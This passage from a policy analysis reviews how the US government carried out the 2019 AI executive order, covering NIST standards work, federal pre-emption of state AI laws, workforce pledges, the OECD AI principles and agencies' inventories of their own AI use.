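The order's work on technical standards went better, at least at the start. Standards are agreed specifications for how a system is built, tested or described. They can let products from different companies work together and give buyers a common way to compare them. In the United States, private organisations usually write them by consensus among companies, researchers and others with an interest. OSTP wanted AI standards to follow the same "market-driven" model, with the government taking an active part.

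Voluntary standards can acquire legal force. A 1995 law requires federal agencies to use them in purchasing and regulation instead of their own standards, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A company that ignores a voluntary standard may therefore later have to meet it under a government contract or regulation. Large companies can afford to send more experts to the meetings where these standards are written, which gives them a chance to favour their own products. M-21-06 addressed this risk by telling agencies not to help established companies shut out competitors.

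The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published its plan for federal involvement in AI standards on 9 August 2019, a day before the deadline. OSTP called the plan the first strategy of its kind and listed four roles for agencies: doing research that supports standards, helping to write them, buying products that meet them, and adopting policies that support them. The plan dealt with how agencies would take part in other organisations' standards work, and it contained no finished standard that a developer could apply to a product.

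NIST came closer to that with its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress had asked for the framework in the National AI Initiative Act, so it did not come from the 2019 plan alone. It fits the same approach, since M-21-06 had named risk frameworks among the alternatives to regulation. The framework is voluntary, so it has an effect only where organisations choose to adopt it, as Lawrence and colleagues noted.

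The institute has since worked more directly with AI developers. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute there to test advanced models, and the second Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The new name again pairs standards with innovation, as the 2019 policy did.

### State laws and the orders of 2025

M-21-06 probably still applies, although its practical effect is now small. In September 2025 GAO listed the 2019 order among the sources of current AI requirements for agencies. An April 2025 memorandum from OMB replaced the Biden administration's guidance on the government's own use of AI, a subject that M-21-06 explicitly excludes. Neither document settles whether regulators must still follow the principles in M-21-06, whose only deadline passed in 2021.

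Vought's approach to state laws has become more important than it seemed in 2020. He told agencies to consider how a federal rule would affect state and local action. In some circumstances, he wrote, they could use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that prevented a national market. He also told them to consider not regulating where a uniform national standard was not essential.

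These instructions are in tension. A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it that power, and it generally does so by issuing its own rule. An agency that follows the memorandum's advice to hold back from regulating will usually leave the states free to act.

Trump's second administration returned to the 2019 theme of removing barriers to AI innovation with Executive Order 14179, of 23 January 2025. It also took a more direct approach to the states. According to the law firm Epstein Becker & Green, Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, made it federal policy to remove state-law obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI.

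In 2020, an agency might pursue a national standard in a particular field if it could justify a rule. The 2025 order made a national standard a general goal and directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. These challenges don't require an agency to write a regulation first, but they do need a legal basis that judges will accept, because an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

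## Workforce training, international principles and government use of AI

In section 7 of the order, the White House told agencies that award educational grants to "consider AI as a priority area" within their existing fellowship and service programmes, which ranged from high-school fellowships to direct commissions in the armed forces. The order offered workers no new programme or money. Eligible programmes were to prefer American citizens as far as the law allowed. This limited what they could do for AI research, because many graduate students in computing at American universities come from abroad.

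OSTP wrote in its executive summary that the president had "directed all Federal agencies to prioritize AI-related apprenticeship and job training programs", but the order's instruction was narrower and weaker.

OSTP listed, as evidence of progress, about 40 existing fellowships, internships and grant schemes that it said were supporting students and early-career researchers in AI. Some are clearly connected to AI, such as the Energy Department's AI summer institute, but others are much broader, such as a marine policy fellowship. OSTP did not say how many people in any of them were studying AI, or whether the number had risen since the order.

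The order set a deadline for only one workforce task, which required the Select Committee to send recommendations to the government's science education committee by 12 May 2019. Those recommendations have never appeared publicly. The report instead describes advice the Select Committee was giving the National Council for the American Worker for a national workforce strategy. The order also called for that advice but set no deadline.

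### Programmes older than the order

The best-known measures in the workforce chapter date from 2017 and 2018. OSTP presented them as progress towards an "AI-ready workforce", but it gave their dates and acknowledged that they were general education and training efforts.

The first is $200 million in Education Department grants, which OSTP said private industry had "matched" with $300 million. The White House's *Increasing Access to High-Quality Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics (STEM) Education* (2017), the presidential memorandum behind the grants, set a goal of at least $200 million a year for science and technology education, with a focus on computer science. It does not mention AI.

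All of the federal money was to come from the department's existing grants, as Wolfe (2017) explained in *Trump Orders Education Department to Prioritize STEM & Computer Science Activities*. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2018 would have abolished three grant programmes that could have supplied the funds. Technology companies promised just over $300 million across five years, or about $60 million a year against a federal goal of $200 million, so "matched" overstates their contribution.

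The White House memorandum required the department to report each year how it had spent the money and whether access to computer science had improved. Two of those reports should have existed by February 2020, but OSTP cited no results from either.

The second measure was a June 2017 executive order, which OSTP credited with "establishing industry-recognized apprenticeships", which outside organisations would develop separately from the government's registered system. But according to the Department of Labor's *Apprenticeship Programs, Labor Standards for Registration* (2022), the order directed the Labor Secretary only to consider regulations for such apprenticeships, and it created a task force on expanding apprenticeship in general.

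In September 2022, after a review that President Biden had ordered, the Department of Labor (2022) announced that it was abolishing industry-recognised apprenticeships, which it considered a lower-quality duplicate of the registered system. It said registered apprenticeships offered better training and protections, including wages that rise as the apprentice progresses.

### The employers' pledge

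The workforce chapter covers the Pledge to America's Workers, which the White House launched in July 2018. OSTP wrote that over 400 companies had promised more than 14 million education and training opportunities by February 2020. Trump had described the pledged opportunities as jobs, but ProPublica's *What Happened to All the Jobs Trump Promised?* pointed out that they were for retraining and continuing education.

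Much of the training would have happened without the pledge. When the total was 6.3 million, CNN (2018) interviewed many of the largest signatories and found that they had mostly counted programmes they were already planning. Walmart's million opportunities over five years roughly matched its existing rate of training. A construction trade group that had pledged 172,500 said it would have taken all the same steps without the pledge. General Motors counted its internships, and FedEx counted its long-standing help with tuition fees.

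One exception was IPC, an association of electronics manufacturers, which typically certified about 55,000 people a year and pledged a million over five years, nearly four times that rate. Its president told CNN that the pledge had helped it do more, but conceded that some of the increase would have happened anyway. The White House said it had not wanted to exclude companies that already had training programmes. Including them was reasonable for a publicity campaign, but it means the total cannot be used to measure what the campaign added.

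Nobody seems to have checked how much of the training took place. The pledge was not binding, as the Associated Press noted in VOA's *AP Fact Check* (2019), and companies might train fewer people if the economy weakened. In *Measuring and Encouraging Employer-led Training Investments* (2019), the government's own American Workforce Policy Advisory Board recommended that the pledge's website show pledges turning into actual training, and complained of a "complete lack of data" on employers' investment in skills.

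The White House's total eventually reached 16,438,805 opportunities from more than 460 organisations. Its archived list shows how many each organisation pledged, from three at a car dealership to more than a million at a manufacturers' association. The list has no column for training delivered or the subject taught, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the training related to AI. UiPath, which sells automation software, pledged 750,000 opportunities, and the hotel group Marriott pledged 500,000. The pledges covered five years, a period that extended well beyond the end of the administration.

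Trump's second administration has revived the approach with an explicit focus on AI. An executive order of April 2025 created a White House task force on AI education and told the Labor Department to expand AI-related apprenticeships, this time within the registered system. Companies have also signed a White House pledge to provide AI teaching materials and training for schools.

### The OECD principles

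The international chapter has a firmer achievement to report. In May 2019 the United States and more than 40 other countries endorsed a set of AI principles at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mainly of wealthy democracies. OSTP summarised them under two headings:

| Principles for trustworthy AI | Recommendations to governments |
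|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Invest in AI research and development |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Foster a digital ecosystem for AI |
| Transparency and explainability | Provide a policy environment that enables AI |
| Robustness, security and safety | Build people's skills and prepare for changes in work |
| Accountability | Cooperate internationally |

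The principles are not legally binding, so a government that endorses them makes a political commitment and decides for itself how to meet it. Under the transparency principle, for example, people harmed by an AI system's output should be able to challenge it. One country might pass a law requiring this, while another might rely on companies' complaints procedures, and both could say they were following the principle.

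OSTP gave two accounts of the American role in developing the OECD AI principles. In their opening letter, Kratsios and Parker wrote that the administration had "led the development of the first international statement on AI Principles", and the executive summary also says the United States led the work, but the chapter itself says the United States "joined with other OECD countries" to advance the principles. The chapter does not identify any text that American officials drafted or any negotiation they chaired.

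It is safer to say that the United States joined in developing the OECD's AI principles than that it led the work. The OECD convened an expert group of more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society to work out the principles, and member governments then negotiated the final text. American officials and experts took part, and the United States may well have had more influence than most countries. OSTP noted that the principles share many of the Initiative's priorities, such as long-term research and fewer barriers to innovation. But those priorities were common in national AI strategies at the time, so the similarity is weak evidence of who led.

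The word "first" also needs some qualification. In 2018, before the order, Kratsios led the American delegation to a technology meeting of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. The ministers issued a joint statement on AI that supported privacy, accountability, safe applications and efforts to prevent misuse. The OECD text is longer, more systematic and better described as a set of principles, but the G7 statement addressed some of the same topics. The chapter's two examples of bilateral science agreements, with Britain in 2017 and France in 2018, also predate the order.

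In June 2019 the G20 adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's, which OSTP welcomed as "expanding their impact around the world". The G20 includes China and Russia, neither of which had endorsed the OECD version. In the same chapter, OSTP warned about authoritarian governments using AI to infringe on their citizens' rights. China's acceptance of the G20 text suggests that non-binding principles may do little to constrain a government that interprets them differently.

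The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 to take account of newer technology, and amended its AI principles in May 2024. The amendments gave more attention to misinformation, the environment and safety, including the ability to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

American policy has moved away from broad agreements of this kind. In February 2025, the United States declined to sign the declaration from an international AI summit in Paris. That September, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Neither step withdrew American support for the OECD principles, which give no international body control over AI.

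The administration has focused on exports. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats the spread of American AI technology abroad as a cornerstone of American leadership, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The plan keeps the 2019 order's aim of opening foreign markets but relies much less on shared principles.

### AI in government offices

In the report's last chapter, on agencies' own use of AI, OSTP argued that AI could make the government more responsive and efficient. It listed agencies that were using AI to process grant applications, improve nautical charts and predict when equipment would need repair, but gave no figures for time or money saved.

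The chapter does not clearly distinguish plans from results. For example, OSTP listed checking contract solicitations, the documents in which agencies invite bids, among agencies' existing uses of AI. A page later, it described the same work as a pilot at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. Solicitations must comply with federal regulations, and checking them by hand is slow because agencies write them differently. OSTP wrote that an AI tool "could" do the check automatically, but did not report how often the pilot version got the answer right.

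GSA also ran a new AI Center of Excellence, which helped other agencies find suitable uses for AI and build the systems. For example, it might help an agency with a backlog of forms build software that reads and sorts text. Such help is attractive to small agencies that cannot afford their own specialists. Congress gave the centre a basis in law through the AI in Government Act of 2020 (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*).

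The Defense Department had a much larger operation, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which it had set up in 2018, before the order. The center was meant to build data, tools and standards that the armed services could reuse, and its projects ranged from predictive maintenance and disaster relief to warfighting. In 2022 the department merged it into the office of a new Chief Digital and AI Officer, and it proposed a budget of $435 million for that office in fiscal year 2025. Wang and colleagues found that the other agencies requesting money for their chief AI officers asked for an average of $270,000.

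The Energy Department opened its Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office in 2019 to coordinate AI work within the department and with other agencies. OSTP said the office was working with the Defense Department's AI centre on responses to wildfires and floods, and with the health and veterans' departments on medical projects. The chapter describes the purpose of these projects but doesn't report any results.

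All these offices needed staff who understood AI, but OSTP reported only that agencies were "exploring appropriate approaches" to hiring, training and keeping them. Later job advertisements suggest slow progress. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 56,000 federal technical job listings since 2016, of which just under 3 per cent mentioned AI skills. The share rose from zero in 2016 to around 8 per cent in 2024, helped by a Biden administration recruitment drive.

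The second Trump administration then cut the federal workforce. Brookings warned that the cuts may have hit recent AI recruits hardest, because employees on probation are easier to dismiss, though it could not determine how many had left. The administration has announced the US Tech Force, which brings in technologists for two years. The program may fill gaps quickly, but an agency that buys a system from a contractor will still need someone who understands it after those two years.

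### From a promise to an inventory

OSTP promised that the government would "develop a governance approach" to its own use of AI. This led to Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed on 3 December 2020. The order set principles for civilian agencies' use of AI and required each agency to compile an inventory of its uses every year and publish what it could. It exempted national security systems, AI research and ordinary commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors.

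An inventory is a modest form of oversight, but other forms depend on it. A person cannot contest an algorithm's part in a benefits decision without knowing that the agency uses one, and Congress needs to know that a system exists before it can ask how well it works.

In late 2022, Lawrence and colleagues found that 11 of the 23 large agencies known to use AI had published no inventory. The Biden administration later tightened the requirements, and Wang and colleagues credited OMB with making the inventories easier to find by requiring agencies to post them at a consistent web address. They also found that agencies complied far better with a newer requirement to publish plans for governing their own AI than with the 2019 order's call for regulatory plans. By October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies had published a governance plan or declared that they did not use AI.

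The second Trump administration revoked Biden's main AI order but kept the inventories and the chief AI officers. According to Brookings, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69 per cent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, when 21 agencies took part.

The lists are most useful for showing which agencies use AI and for what. Five large agencies have accounted for more than half of all entries in each of the past three years, while the 11 small agencies that took part in 2025 contributed only 60 in total. Over half of the Justice Department's entries support law enforcement, and 45 per cent of those from Veterans Affairs concern health care.

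The total is a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. Each entry counts once, whether it is a small office tool or a system that affects thousands of people. Agencies report their own uses, and some are unsure what to include. OMB clarified its instructions in 2024 and 2025, so part of the growth probably reflects fuller reporting. The lists also omit work by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Trump set up in 2025. Brookings found that nearly 60 per cent of the entries that give a stage of development were pilots or not yet deployed.

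The count also does not measure whether the systems work or are safe. The entries most relevant to those questions are the 445 that agencies labelled "high-impact" in 2025, about 12 per cent of the total. The label covers AI that serves as the "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. The Biden administration had used a broader test that also covered systems that "significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings could match 207 uses with the earlier label to entries in the 2025 lists. Agencies kept 175 of them as high-impact and downgraded 32. Nine of the downgraded uses are in Justice Department law enforcement, including tools for sorting threats reported to FBI field offices.

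A downgrade matters because agencies must give extra information about high-impact systems, covering testing before deployment, assessment of likely effects, monitoring and ways to appeal. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems already in use lacked at least part of this information, so a person affected by one may find it on a public list and still not learn how the agency tested it or how to appeal.
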